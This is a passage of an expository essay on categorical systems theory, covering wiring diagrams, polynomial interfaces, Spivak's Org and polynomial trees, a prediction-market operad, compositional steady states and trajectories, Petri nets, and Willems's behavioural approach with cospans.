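dQ₁/dt = −0.1Q₁ + 0.075Q₂ + 1.5 and dQ₂/dt = 0.1Q₁ − 0.2Q₂ + 3.

A textbook usually writes these two equations down at once. In the algebra, the equations for each tank don't mention the other tank, and the diagram connects them. This separation is possible because, as with Moore machines, each output depends only on the state.

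If outputs could depend directly on inputs, the problem with loops would return. For example, suppose a system has state Q, input u and output w = Q + du for some constant d. If its output is connected to its input, then u = w, so w = Q + dw. This gives w = Q/(1 − d) unless d = 1. If d = 1, there is no solution when Q is not zero, and every w is a solution when Q is zero.

Even when outputs depend only on the state, feedback can produce an equation whose solution lasts only a finite time. Let dQ/dt = u, with output Q². For any continuous input, Q stays finite at all times. But if we connect the output to the input, the equation becomes dQ/dt = Q². Starting from Q = 1 at t = 0, its solution is 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. The diagram always determines an equation for the whole system, but the whole may lack good properties that its parts have, such as solutions that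 exist for all time.

### Fixed boxes and wires

Each of these constructions begins with a wiring diagram drawn in advance, which sets how many boxes there are, which signals each box can send and receive, and where the wires go. None of this changes while the machines run. Libkind and Myers use the term "composition pattern" for a particularly simple connection, such as one without states. A wiring diagram has no states, so nothing that flows through the wires can change it. Spivak's 2026 paper calls such diagrams static and contrasts them with water, which cuts a deeper channel as it flows.

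This is a strong assumption for an embedded agent. Heat from the room might melt the cable to the thermostat, for example. We could model this by making the cable a third box with two states, intact and melted, but then whoever draws the diagram must anticipate the damage.

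## Interfaces and connections that change during interaction

Suppose the thermostat can switch off its sensor to save battery. While it shows "on" or "off", it receives one of three temperature readings, as before. It can also show "standby", which keeps the heater off. On standby its only possible input is a clock tick, which carries no information. The interface is 2y³ + y.

No lens between fixed sets of inputs and outputs can express this. As Spivak notes in *Poly*, such lenses are exactly the maps between monomials, which accept the same inputs at every output. The thermostat accepts three inputs at two of its outputs and one at the third. We could pad the interface to 3y³ by sending a placeholder reading on standby and requiring the thermostat to ignore it, but the interface would not enforce this. If a machine has three states, one for each output, there are 27 × 27 × 3 = 2,187 possible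 machines with the interface 2y³ + y and 27³ = 19,683 with the interface 3y³. In eight-ninths of the machines with the interface 3y³, the state after standby depends on the placeholder reading.

One of the 2,187 machines goes to standby whenever the reading is hot, goes to "off" one step later, and otherwise behaves like the original thermostat. To connect it to the room, we need a map from (2y³ + y) ⊗ 3y² = 6y⁶ + 3y² to y. At six of the nine joint outputs, the map sends the temperature to the thermostat. At the other three, it sends only the tick. The room treats standby as "off". Starting from a cold room with the heater on, the pair runs

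(cold, on) → (mild, on) → (hot, on) → (hot, standby) → (mild, off) → (cold, off) → (cold, on).

The room goes through the same temperatures as with the original thermostat. Two steps on standby would not change them either, but a third would keep the room cold for one step longer.

### Connections that depend on outputs

The wire from the room to the thermostat now exists only at some moments. Spivak and Tan (2015) called this mode-dependence in *Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks*. They gave each box a set of modes, with ports that may differ between modes, and gave the network a wiring diagram for each combination of modes.

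Spivak and Tan's main example is the eye. A nerve cell in the retina can be waiting, firing or recovering, and it has a port for light only while it waits. It fires if the light x exceeds its adaptation level a by at least a threshold α. Firing raises the level to a + x/β, where β is a constant greater than 1, and at every other step the level falls to a/β. After a bright flash, the cell therefore needs more light to fire again. The eye itself is open or shut. They first put the blink reflex in the eye's own update rule, then moved it to a separate box for the pons, a part of the brainstem, which shuts the eye when the average signal from the nerve cells passes a threshold. The second design makes it possible to change the reflex by rewiring the network. They also proved that these networks nest consistently, as fixed wiring diagrams do.

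In *Poly*, Spivak calls that definition "fairly ad hoc" and replaces it with maps of polynomials. A mode becomes part of a position, and the backward part of a map depends on the positions of all the inner boxes, so the wiring can vary with them. For example, a company that buys widgets from one of two suppliers has the interface 2y^W, where W is the set of widgets, and each supplier has the interface Wy. One map from 2y^W ⊗ Wy ⊗ Wy to y gives the company a widget from the first or second supplier, depending on the company's position.

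In another of Spivak's examples, a person assembles a machine by attaching one unit to another. The second unit has the interface y^X, so it needs an input from X at every step. The map must therefore supply a default value until the person attaches the wire. The thermostat needs no default on standby, because its interface then has only one possible input.

These maps have no memory, so the same outputs always give the same wiring. To model a cable that melts when the room is hot and stays melted after the room cools, we need connections with states.

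### Connections with states

A connection with states is itself a system, whose outputs are wirings. Its interface must therefore be a polynomial whose positions are the maps from p to q. This polynomial is the internal hom,

[p, q] = Σ y^(Σ q[φ(i)]),

where the outer sum has one term for each map φ from p to q, and the inner sum runs over the positions i of p. A direction at φ is a pair (i, e), where i is an output of p and e is an input that q accepts at the output φ(i). This pair determines everything that passes through the connection, because φ turns i into an output of q and e into an input of p. For the original thermostat and room, [6y⁶, y] = 46,656y⁶. The coefficient is the number of closed connections from the previous section, and the exponent is the number of joint outputs that the connection can receive.

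A coalgebra on [p, q] is a set of states, each with a map from p to q and a next state for each pair (i, e). The melting cable has two states, intact and melted. When the cable is intact, the connection is the ordinary wiring. When it has melted, the thermostat receives "cold" whatever the temperature, and the room still receives the heater setting. The cable melts permanently if the room is hot while the heater is on. From a cold room with the heater on, the pair first reaches (hot, on) as usual. In the next step the cable melts, but the thermostat still receives "hot" and switches off. The room then cools to mild, but the thermostat receives "cold" and switches on again. One step later the pair returns to (hot, on) and stays there.

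*Learners' Languages* (Spivak, 2021) compares a connection that changes during interaction to an officer in charge of an organisation. The officer sees what the employees do and how the outside world responds, and can then change who reports to whom. The paper's structure is now called Org. Its objects are polynomials, and a connection from p to q is a coalgebra on [p, q]. A fixed wiring is a connection with one state. An ordinary system with interface p is a connection from y to p, because [y, p] is p. To compose a connection from p to q with one from q to r, we pair their states and compose their maps, and each updates its own state from the signals that pass through it. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) writes Org as PC, for polynomial coalgebras.

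Org adds less than it may seem to. For any polynomials p, q and r, maps from r ⊗ p to q correspond to maps from r to [p, q]. When r is Sy^S, a connection with state set S is therefore equivalent to a fixed map from Sy^S ⊗ p to q, which is a fixed connection with one more box that shows its whole state. We can therefore model the melting cable as a box or as a connection, and the pair behaves the same either way. Org lets us compose and compare connections without counting them among the systems they connect, but we still have to anticipate the damage.

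### Dynamic operads and a prediction market

Connections that change can also be the arrows of a category. *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* (Shapiro and Spivak, 2022) defines a dynamic category as one in which each object a has a polynomial p_a, and the arrows from a to b are the states of a coalgebra on [p_a, p_b]. Each arrow therefore acts as a map between interfaces, and the signals passing through it can turn it into a different arrow. Identity arrows never change, and updating a composite must give the composite of the updated arrows. A dynamic operad extends this to connections from many inner boxes to one outer box. A neural network that learns by gradient descent fits a similar definition, with the network's parameters as part of the state.

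Their simplest worked example is a prediction market. Each forecaster outputs a probability for every possible outcome and then receives the actual outcome. The market has the same interface, so one market can be a forecaster in another. The market's state is a list of weights μᵢ that add up to 1 and represent how much it trusts each forecaster. If forecaster i gives outcome x the probability γᵢ(x), then the market's forecast is Σ μᵢγᵢ(x), and when x occurs the new weights are

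μᵢγᵢ(x) / Σ μⱼγⱼ(x).

Suppose two forecasters have equal weights and give an event the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. The market's forecast is 0.6. If the event occurs, the weights become 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. If it does not, they become 1/4 and 3/4. After the event occurs, the same two forecasts would produce a market forecast of 2/3 instead of 0.6, because the connection has changed. We can also read the weights as shares of wealth. Suppose each forecaster bets all its wealth, dividing it between the outcomes in proportion to its probabilities. If each winning bet pays 1 and the price of a bet is the market's forecast for that outcome, the winnings follow the same formula as the weights. Shapiro and Spivak credit this strategy, known as Kelly betting, as a partial inspiration. They do not allow forecasts of zero, which could permanently remove a forecaster's weight or lead to a division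 by zero.

They prove that these markets form a dynamic operad, so grouping forecasters into smaller markets makes no difference. Suppose the two forecasters above, A and B, form a club with equal weights, and the club and a third forecaster, C, have equal weights in a larger market. The club gives the event a probability of 0.6 and C gives it 0.2, so the larger market's forecast is 0.4. The event then occurs.

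| Forecaster | Forecast | Weight before, without the club | Weight after, without the club | Weight after, through the club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Many plausible rules fail this test. If we multiplied each weight by the square of the forecast and rescaled, A would end with a weight of 0.72 through the club and about 0.73 without it. The club's members could then gain or lose weight just by being grouped differently.

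*Dynamic Arrangements in Economic Theory* (2023) applies the same idea to economics, treating positions as problems and directions as their solutions. It uses Org because a fixed structure of games seems "too rigid" for economic interactions that change over time.

### Polynomial trees

In Org, connections can change during interaction, but interfaces stay fixed. Spivak's polynomial trees, introduced in February 2026, allow interfaces to change too. A polynomial tree has a root polynomial, which is the current interface, and another polynomial tree for each position and each direction at that position. After a system produces an output and receives an input, the corresponding branch gives its next interface. If the same polynomial appears throughout the tree, the tree is constant and describes a fixed interface.

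The tree for the login protocol starts with y² + 1, as before. A failed attempt leads back to the start, and a successful one leads to

String·y^String + String·y^Int + 1.

The client can now send a query and receive text, send a change and receive a numerical status code, or log out. The tree rules out a client that sends queries before logging in. If we instead added the two polynomials and used the sum as a fixed interface, that client would fit, along with every client that follows the protocol.

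A second example is a stem cell. Let L be a set of concentration levels. The cell releases a growth factor at some level in L and has three receptors, so its interface is Ly^(L³). A strong signal at the first receptor turns it into a neuron with one receptor, whose interface is Ly^L. A strong signal at the second makes it grow without changing its interface. A strong signal at the third kills it, and its interface becomes 0, the polynomial with no positions.

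In the chess tree, the positions at each stage are White's legal moves, and the directions at each move are Black's legal replies. The tree starts with 20y²⁰, because White has 20 first moves and Black has 20 replies to each. If both players advance their king's pawn two squares, White's next interface has 29 positions. A move that checkmates Black has no directions. A map from the constant tree y to the chess tree assigns White a move after every sequence of replies, so it is a strategy that never leaves White without a legal move.

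### What OrgTr adds to Org

Spivak's OrgTr has polynomial trees as its objects. A connection from one tree to another has a set of states. For each state, it gives a map between the present interfaces and a next state for every pair of signals that can pass. It also gives states, maps and next states for all the interfaces that can come later. Spivak shows why these are needed with an organ made from three stem cells. The organ always has the interface Ly^L, while the three cells together have the interface L³y^(L⁹). At first, the connection combines three concentrations into one and distributes one signal from the environment over nine receptors. If one cell becomes a neuron, only seven receptors remain, and the connection needs a new map from L³y^(L⁷) to Ly^L.

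Org is the part of OrgTr in which all the trees are constant and a connection follows the same rule at every step. Even between constant trees, OrgTr lets the rule depend on the history. This extra generality has had little use so far. Spivak's one extended example is an image-generating neural network whose output grows to a higher resolution during training. He calls it speculative and has not implemented it, and he leaves examples of dynamic categories built on OrgTr to future work.

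### An agent that loses a sensor, builds one, divides or dies

If a reading of "hot" while the heater is on destroys the thermostat's sensor, the tree starts with 2y³, leads to the constant tree 2y after that combination, and returns to its root after any other. To add a sensor that detects whether the window is open, we add a branch to 2y⁶, which has two window readings for each of the three temperatures. In both cases, the connection to the room has to supply a suitable map for the new interface.

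These changes can depend only on the outputs shown and the inputs received. A worn part inside the thermostat cannot change the tree if the wear never affects an output. The thermostat could respond to wear by choosing an output that accepts fewer inputs, as standby does, but then the change is visible in that output.

Division is harder to represent. After a thermostat divides, the two copies side by side have the interface 2y³ ⊗ 2y³ = 4y⁹, and a tree can lead from 2y³ to 4y⁹. However, a connection in OrgTr has a fixed number of inner boxes, so the result is still one box with a larger interface rather than two boxes. The system in that box need not consist of two independent machines, so the tree doesn't determine whether the interface belongs to one agent or two.

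Death causes a technical problem because Spivak represents it by the interface 0, which has no outputs, while a system must show some output in every state. His condition for maps out of the constant tree y implies that a system can run on a tree only if it can choose its outputs so that no input ever leads to 0. If a strong signal at the third receptor kills the stem cell whatever its output, no system can run on the cell's tree, not even one that would never receive such a signal. Similarly, since 0 ⊗ q = 0 for any q, the death of one cell in the organ reduces the joint interface of all three to 0, although the other two are alive.

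Using y for a dead agent avoids both problems. It has one output and one input, so neither carries information. Since y ⊗ q = q, the other systems continue as before. If the thermostat dies, the connection must supply a heater setting for the room, such as "off". The polynomial 1 would not work, because a system that accepts no inputs stops everything in parallel with it.

### Must the tree list every future interface?

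A polynomial tree has a branch for every possible history, so it seems to require a list of everything that could ever happen to an agent's interface. No one could write such a list for a real-world agent.

Spivak defines a polynomial tree as a behaviour tree for the polynomial u ◁ u, where u = Σ y^N and N ranges over the permitted sizes of sets. A position of u ◁ u gives a number of positions and, for each one, a number of directions, which is enough to specify a polynomial. A polynomial tree is therefore the behaviour of a machine whose outputs are interfaces, so a small machine can specify an infinite tree without the tree being written out. The login protocol needs two states, "logged out" and "logged in", and the thermostat with the fragile sensor also needs two.

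The interfaces don't have to come from a finite list either. Suppose the thermostat gains a new two-valued sensor each time it receives the reading "cold". Its interface can then be 2y³, 2y⁶, 2y¹², 2y²⁴ and so on. All of these interfaces can be described in one line.

Someone must still choose the rule in advance, and a kind of damage that the rule omits cannot occur in the model. This limitation applies to the transition table of any Moore machine, not just to polynomial trees. Spivak's results about composing connections hold for every tree, so we can use them without knowing which tree describes a given agent. A more serious difficulty arises if the agent itself uses the model. The agent may not know what will damage its sensors, but in a polynomial tree each history leads to exactly one next interface, and the model has no probabilities over trees. The tree also doesn't rank the changes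 an agent could make to itself, so it doesn't determine how the agent should decide whether to make them.

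## When the behaviour of the parts determines the behaviour of the whole

If the heater is held on, the room warms up and stays hot, and if it is held off, the room cools and stays cold. The thermostat also settles if its reading never changes. But the room and thermostat together never settle, as we found by listing all six joint states. For larger systems, such a list soon becomes too long to write. Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, gives a way to find the steady states of a whole system from those of its parts.

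### Steady states and matrices

A steady state for the input i is a state s with u(s, i) = s, so the machine stays in s while the input is i. Spivak counts a machine's steady states in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. Each entry is the number of steady states for that row's input that give that column's output.

| Room, heater held | cold | mild | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
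| on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

| Thermostat, reading held at | on | off |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 1 | 0 |
| mild | 1 | 1 |
| hot | 0 | 1 |

Now let the room's output feed the thermostat's input, and leave the heater under outside control. A joint state is steady exactly when the room is steady for the outside setting and the thermostat is steady for the temperature that the room then shows. To count such states for a given setting and output, we multiply the two entries for each temperature and add up the results. This is matrix multiplication, and the product is

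| Heater held | thermostat on | thermostat off |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0 | 1 |
| off | 1 | 0 |

With the heater held on, for example, the only steady state has a hot room and a thermostat that is off. Closing the loop sets the heater to the thermostat's output, so only the diagonal entries of the matrix still count. Their sum, the trace, is 0, so the closed loop has no steady state.

If we reverse the thermostat's rule, so that it switches on when the room is hot and off when the room is cold, its matrix has the rows (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The product with the room's matrix then has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its trace is 2, so there are two steady states, a hot room with the heater on and a cold room with the heater off, as we found earlier by swapping the readings.

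Spivak proves that this works for every wiring diagram. Machines in parallel correspond to the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by each entry of the other, and feedback corresponds to a partial trace. A chain of ten machines with 1,000 states each has 10³⁰ joint states, but if each signal has three possible values, the method needs only 3,000 checks per machine and then nine products of 3 × 3 matrices. Spivak also covers differential equations and shows that the linear stability of steady states can be calculated compositionally too.

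### Maps between systems

The trace rules out a steady state but gives no hint of the six-step cycle. To treat steady states, cycles and trajectories together, we need maps between systems. Take two Moore machines, with readouts r and r′ and updates u and u′. A map from the first to the second consists of a function x from states to states, a function a from outputs to outputs, and a function b that takes an output and an input of the first machine to an input of the second. These must satisfy

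r′(x(s)) = a(r(s)) and u′(x(s), b(r(s), i)) = x(u(s, i)).

We therefore get the same result whether we run the first machine for a step and then translate, or translate first and then run the second machine for a step.

A map can be a simulation. The room with a window can do everything the original room does, and the map that shows this keeps states and outputs the same and sends each heater setting to the same setting with the window closed. A map can also be a coarse-graining, which merges states. For example, the three-state thermostat maps to the original one by merging off with off′. But many mergers are not maps. If we merge mild and hot into "warm", the next state is no longer determined when the heater is off. A warm room stays warm if it was hot but becomes cold if it was mild, so the merged room has no update function.

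The functions a and b together form a map between interfaces that *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) calls a chart. A lens maps outputs forward and inputs back, while a chart maps both forward. There are three lenses from y to the room's interface 3y², one for each temperature, because both heater settings must map to the single input of y. There are six charts, one for each pair of a temperature and a setting. A steady state needs such a pair, so a lens cannot describe it.

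We therefore have two kinds of arrow between interfaces, and a double category includes both. It consists of objects, two kinds of arrow between them, and squares whose left and right sides are arrows of one kind and whose top and bottom sides are arrows of the other. Arrows of each kind compose as in an ordinary category. We can paste squares side by side or one above another, and if four squares form a two-by-two grid, we get the same result whether we paste the rows or the columns first. Baez and Master (2018), in *Open Petri Nets*, credit the notion to Charles Ehresmann's work in the 1960s.

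In the double category of Moore machine interfaces, the left and right sides of a square are lenses, and the top and bottom are charts. The square exists if the two routes around it agree. An output of the inner interface on the left must reach the same outer output on the right by either route, and an input of the outer interface on the left must reach the same inner input on the right. Since a system is a lens from Sy^S to its interface, a map between systems is also a square, and its top comes from the function between their sets of states. Pasting a square whose sides are wirings below this one gives a map between the wired systems, so behaviours of the parts give behaviours of the whole.

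### Clocks

Myers treats a behaviour of a system as a map from a simple system, which we can call a clock, into that system. The clocks in the table all output their whole state, and the discrete ones have only one input, a tick.

| Clock | What a map from it picks out |
|---|---|
| one state, which never changes | a steady state |
| n hours, then back to the first | a run that repeats every n steps |
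| 0, 1, 2, … | a trajectory |
| ds/dt = 1 on the real line | a solution of a differential equation for all time |

For instance, a map from the counting clock assigns a state sₙ, an output oₙ and an input iₙ to each number n. The two equations for maps become r(sₙ) = oₙ and u(sₙ, iₙ) = sₙ₊₁, which define a trajectory.

Myers's theorem generalises the result on steady states. If a clock exposes its entire state, maps from it compose by matrix arithmetic, with sets instead of numbers as entries. The rows are the possible histories of inputs, the columns are the possible histories of outputs, and each entry is the set of runs with those two histories. For the six-hour clock, the room's matrix has 2⁶ = 64 rows and 3⁶ = 729 columns. Multiplying it by the thermostat's matrix and taking the trace gives 6, one for each point at which the cycle can start. For clocks with one to five hours, the trace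 is 0.

Every run of the whole should contain one run of each part, because the joint state at each hour determines what each part outputs, and the wiring then determines what each part receives. But a map from the clock must send the clock's output to the part's output, so if the clock had the same output at two hours, the part would too. The clock must therefore expose its state so that the part's output can differ from hour to hour.

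Suppose we cover the face of the six-hour clock, so that its output is the same at every hour. The closed pair of room and thermostat also has just one output, so all six runs of its cycle are still maps from the covered clock. But the room's output is its whole state, so a run with constant output must stay in one state, and the same is true of the thermostat. The only runs left for the parts are steady states, and the room's don't match the thermostat's, so none of the whole's six runs come from runs of the parts. Composition is lax in this case, meaning that matching runs of the parts always combine into a run of the whole, but the whole can have other runs.

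For differential equations, Myers's theorem implies that solving each part for every possible history of its inputs and then matching the solutions gives the same result as connecting the equations first and then solving them. He suggests that this could speed up the approximation of large systems with many repeated parts, but leaves the idea to future work. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any solutions match. In the earlier example, where a system with dQ/dt = u feeds its output Q² back into its input, the only solution for all time is Q = 0. On a clock that runs only from 0 to 1, there are many others, such as 1/(2 − t). Letting the length of the clock vary leads to sheaves, which are discussed later.

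### Paths that cross a join several times

Petri nets are a well-known example of lax composition. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. Baez and Master make a net open by marking some places as inputs and some as outputs, and join two nets by gluing the outputs of one to the inputs of the other. The reachability relation of an open net records which arrangements of tokens on the outputs can result from each arrangement on the inputs, with no tokens left elsewhere. Deciding reachability can take enormous time and memory, so it would help to do it part by part.

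Suppose two offices process a form. The first checks new forms and countersigns stamped ones. The second stamps checked forms and sends out countersigned ones. In the glued net, a form can go from new to checked, stamped, countersigned and sent, crossing between the offices three times. If we compose the two reachability relations, the first office finishes its work before the second starts, so the form is checked and stamped but never sent. Baez and Master prove that reachability is lax in general, which means that the composed relations include only what the glued net can do, but can leave some of it out.

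Composing the relations repeatedly would fix this example, but it would not help if the first office also kept a carbon copy in a drawer and countersigned the form only when the copy matched. The copy would be a token left behind when the checked form moves on, and reachability relations leave out runs that leave tokens behind. Baez and Master's other description of a net composes exactly. It records every process the net can carry out, including those that stop halfway, and we can compute these processes for small nets and glue them together.

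People often call a behaviour emergent when a whole has it and its parts do not. The heating cycle is emergent in this loose sense, because neither the room nor the thermostat cycles when its input is constant. But the runs of the parts on a six-hour clock completely determine the cycle. Lax composition suggests a stricter sense, in which a behaviour is emergent if no matching behaviours of the same kind in the parts combine to produce it. Fong and Spivak call this a generative effect. In this sense, the heating cycle is emergent for the covered clock but not for the visible one, and sending the form is emergent for reachability but not for processes. Whether a behaviour is emergent therefore depends on what we record about the parts.

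A behaviour that is not emergent can still be hard to predict. For example, the room's matrix for the six-hour clock has 46,656 entries, and we used it to analyse a pair with only six joint states. Exact composition saves work only if the signals between the parts are much simpler than the parts.

### Random systems

Myers's 2020 framework already included random systems, but a map from the counting clock can follow a random system only through steps that have only one possible result, because each tick of the clock has only one possible result. If the thermostat's relay sticks one time in ten, no trajectory given by such a map could include a reading of "hot" while the heater is on.

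A trajectory of a random system must include the joint distribution of the states at different times. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, explains why the distribution of the state at each step is not enough. Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails at each of two steps. The probability that it shows different faces at the two steps is ½ if somebody tosses it again in between, 0 if it stays on the table, and 1 if somebody turns it over. The distributions at each step are the same in all three cases.

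Joint distributions make it harder to combine parts. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or hot, and it contains two unreliable thermostats. Each is on with probability 0.9 if the room is cold and 0.1 if it is hot. We know the joint distribution of the temperature and each thermostat, but these do not determine how often both thermostats are on. Wang uses the conditional product, which assumes that the parts are independent once we know the signals they share. Both thermostats are then on with probability

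0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

If the thermostats shared a faulty power supply and always failed together, the probability would be 0.5. So the behaviour of the parts determines the behaviour of the whole only if the parts influence one another solely through the wires. Otherwise, the model needs another wire, or another box for the power supply.

With this assumption, Wang constructs a double category in which trajectories of parts combine into trajectories of the whole. Each update must be an ordinary function with an extra input that carries the randomness. The relay still fits, since we can give it a random number from 1 to 10 at each step and let it stick on 1. The extra input can also represent a choice with no known probability, so the theory can handle imprecise probabilities.

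Lynch and colleagues keep random updates and change the clock. In the simpler of their two versions, the clock's state is a list of random seeds, and each tick adds a new one. A map from this clock to a machine assigns a state of the machine to each list, so that adding a random seed produces the machine's own distribution over next states. In the other version, the clock tracks the information available at each time, and their main theorem shows that maps from it correspond exactly to the trajectories that probability theorists already use. They also give a clock for machines that can go to any of several next states without probabilities. They know of no established definition of a trajectory for these machines, and leave readers to judge whether theirs is useful.

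A shared clock doesn't remove the need for independence. If both unreliable thermostats used the same seeds in the same way, each would follow a correct trajectory. But they would always fail together, so their trajectories taken together would not be a trajectory of two independent machines.

### Theories and doctrines

Before double categories, different approaches dealt with connections and maps separately. Operad algebras describe how to connect systems but leave out maps, and much of the work on coalgebras studies maps and leaves out connections. Capucci (2025), in *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, lists both among the sources that the double-categorical approach distils. Libkind and Myers combine them in what they call double operadic systems theory. Its connections act on systems as in an operad, and its maps can change the interface. They define a theory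 of systems as a set of answers to a few questions:

- What is a system, and what is its interface?
- How can interfaces interact, and how does an interaction combine systems?
- What is a map between systems, or between interfaces?
- When can we combine maps along the same interactions as the systems?

A doctrine produces a whole family of such theories from simpler data. Libkind and Myers describe three main doctrines.

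| Doctrine | How systems combine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| generalised Moore machines | outputs feed inputs, through lenses | Moore machines, Markov decision processes, differential equations |
| port-plugging | parts are glued together at marked ports | Petri nets, stock-and-flow diagrams |
| variable sharing | systems agree on the values of shared variables | Willems's control theory, Lagrangian mechanics |

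For generalised Moore machines, the main choice is what counts as a change. In an ordinary machine, a change at a state is a next state. In a random machine it is a distribution over next states, and in a differential equation it is a rate of change. Once we have made this choice, the doctrine supplies the interfaces, connections and maps.

Because doctrines depend systematically on their data, a suitable map between two sets of data gives a map between the theories. For example, replacing each finite probability distribution with the set of outcomes that have positive probability turns every random machine into one that only has possible next states. A relay that sticks with probability 0.1 becomes a relay that may or may not stick. Forgetting the probabilities before or after we connect the machines gives the same result. A behaviour can also be a map between theories, from one where systems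 have states and inputs to one where they are sets of possible histories. Libkind and Myers note that some of these maps are lax.

### Must a theory specify what a system is?

Libkind and Myers write that nobody quite agrees on what a system is, and that "they shouldn't have to". An introduction to the field, Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021), similarly claims that its lessons apply to any sort of system. Myers's theorem gives this claim considerable support. A single proof covers populations of rabbits and foxes as well as thermostats, and it does not depend on any view about whether a population or a thermostat is really a system.

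The claim is narrower than it sounds, though, because Libkind and Myers assume that every system has an interface and that its environment needs to know only what happens there. The melting cable breaks this assumption until we redraw the interface. We also still have to find the behaviours for each new theory. Myers's 2020 definitions covered random machines, but Lynch and colleagues report that before their own paper, nobody knew whether theories of such machines had suitable clocks.

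We can treat the room and the thermostat as two connected systems or as a single closed one, and we can move the relay from the thermostat's box into the room's. The theory allows all of these descriptions and guarantees that they agree about the joint behaviour, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them. To decide which part of the world is an embedded agent, we need a criterion from outside the theory.

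## Connecting systems without inputs and outputs

In the wiring diagrams for the thermostat and the room, each wire carries a signal one way. But when two rooms share a thin wall, heat flows through it at a rate that depends on both temperatures, and one room gains the heat the other loses, so each room affects the other. The control theorist Jan Willems argued that most physical connections are like this, and that a theory of systems should not start from inputs and outputs.

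### Laws as constraints

Willems argues in *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* that physical laws describe which values can occur together, not which variables cause others. The gas law links pressure, volume and temperature without specifying which of them responds to the others. Similarly, a resistor of R ohms obeys V = RI, where V is the voltage across it and I is the current through it, whether we attach it to a source that fixes the voltage or to one that fixes the current.

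Willems therefore defines a system by its behaviour, the set of all trajectories its laws allow. The trajectories describe variables at the system's terminals, where it can connect to other things. When we connect two terminals, the systems share variables. One variable takes the same value on both sides, and another sums to zero, with flows or pushes into a system counted as positive.

| Terminal | Equal on both sides | Sums to zero |
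|---|---|---|
| electrical | potential | current |
| mechanical | position | force |
| thermal | temperature | heat flow |
| hydraulic | pressure | mass flow |

Willems's best example is a weld. The natural input to a loose block of metal is the force on it, and the natural output is its position. Welding two blocks together equates their positions, which are both outputs. A directed wiring diagram can't represent this, because every wire must end at an input. He remarks that welders and bricklayers make such connections dozens of times a day.

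He concedes that inputs and outputs may suit signal processing and parts of feedback control. In *Double Categories of Open Systems*, Baez (2025) similarly treats one-way influence as a useful approximation, more common in engineered systems than in nature. Reciprocity holds widely in physics, meaning that if one system can affect another, the second can also affect the first.

### Two resistors

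A 2-ohm resistor has terminals 1 and 2, and a 3-ohm resistor has terminals 3 and 4. Their laws are

V₁ − V₂ = 2I₁ and I₁ + I₂ = 0,

V₃ − V₄ = 3I₃ and I₃ + I₄ = 0,

where each V is now the potential at one terminal and each I is the current flowing in there. To connect the resistors in series, we join terminals 2 and 3, so V₂ = V₃ and I₂ + I₃ = 0. Then I₃ = I₁, and adding the two voltage equations gives

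V₁ − V₄ = 5I₁.

The potential in the middle has dropped out, and the pair has the same law as a single 5-ohm resistor.

To connect the resistors in parallel, we join terminals 1 and 3 to one outside terminal and terminals 2 and 4 to another. Both resistors have the same voltage V across them, so the total current is I = V/2 + V/3 = 5V/6. Therefore V = 1.2I, which is the law of a 1.2-ohm resistor.

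If each resistor had current as its input and voltage as its output, connecting two in parallel would equate two outputs, as the weld does. If voltage were the input, connecting them in series would equate two outputs, because the currents must be equal. Describing each resistor as a relation between current and voltage allows both connections without changing the resistors.

### Gluing with cospans

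A cospan is a pair of arrows into the same object, X → M ← Y. To describe a circuit as a cospan, let M be its set of nodes and X and Y two sets of terminals. The arrows are functions that assign a node to each terminal. A second circuit, Y → N ← Z, shares the terminals Y. To compose the two, we put M and N side by side and, for each terminal in Y, merge its node in M with its node in N. The resulting set of nodes is called a pushout. When two resistors are connected in series, Y has one element, which merges the right end of one resistor with the left end of the other. Dividing the terminals into X and Y is only a convention for deciding what to glue to what, and does not make them inputs and outputs.

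A circuit has resistors as well as a set of nodes, and Brendan Fong's decorated cospans attach this extra data to M. They require a rule that gives the possible decorations of each set, and a way to combine decorations when we glue. In Fong's original version, the decorations of M form a set, so two of them are either equal or different. But when we glue three circuits in a row, which pair we glue first can affect how the resistors in the result are labelled, just as ((s, t), u) differs from (s, (t, u)). The two results are the same circuit with different labels, but in a set of decorations they are simply different elements.

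Structured cospans avoid this problem by putting the whole system in the middle. We choose a category of systems, such as circuits and the maps between them, and a functor L that turns a set of terminals into a bare system, which for circuits has those nodes and no resistors. A structured cospan is then L(X) → C ← L(Y), where X and Y are sets of terminals and C is a circuit. The category of circuits already has maps that relabel resistors, so circuits that differ only in those labels can be matched. John Baez and Kenny Courser developed this version around 2020 and later learned that Fiadeiro and Schmitt had found it, under the same name, in 2007. We can also repair decorated cospans by letting the decorations form a category, but this requires more complicated mathematics. Baez reports that structured cospans are usually easier to work with and more common in software.

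Differential equations are the main exception. Baez decorates a set of variables with an equation for each variable's rate of change. If gluing merges two variables, he adds their rates. We can rebuild the model of rabbits and foxes this way from three systems. The first contains only breeding rabbits, dr/dt = αr, the second only hunting, dr/dt = −cfr and df/dt = krf, and the third only the deaths of foxes, df/dt = −δf. When we share r and f and add the rates, we get the Lotka–Volterra equations again. This time the parts are processes that act on the same two populations, so we need not decide what each population sends to the other. The standard method for turning decorated cospans into structured ones fails for these systems, although Baez notes that nobody has proved that every method must fail.

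Adding rates is a choice that does not suit every variable. It works for forces, because the forces on an object add up, and for chemical reactions that produce the same substance. But suppose two blocks each have mass m, position q and momentum p, so that dq/dt = p/m for each. If we merge their positions and momenta, adding the rates gives dq/dt = 2p/m, the equation for a block of mass m/2, whereas welding the blocks together would make a block of mass 2m.

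### Undirected wiring diagrams and black boxes

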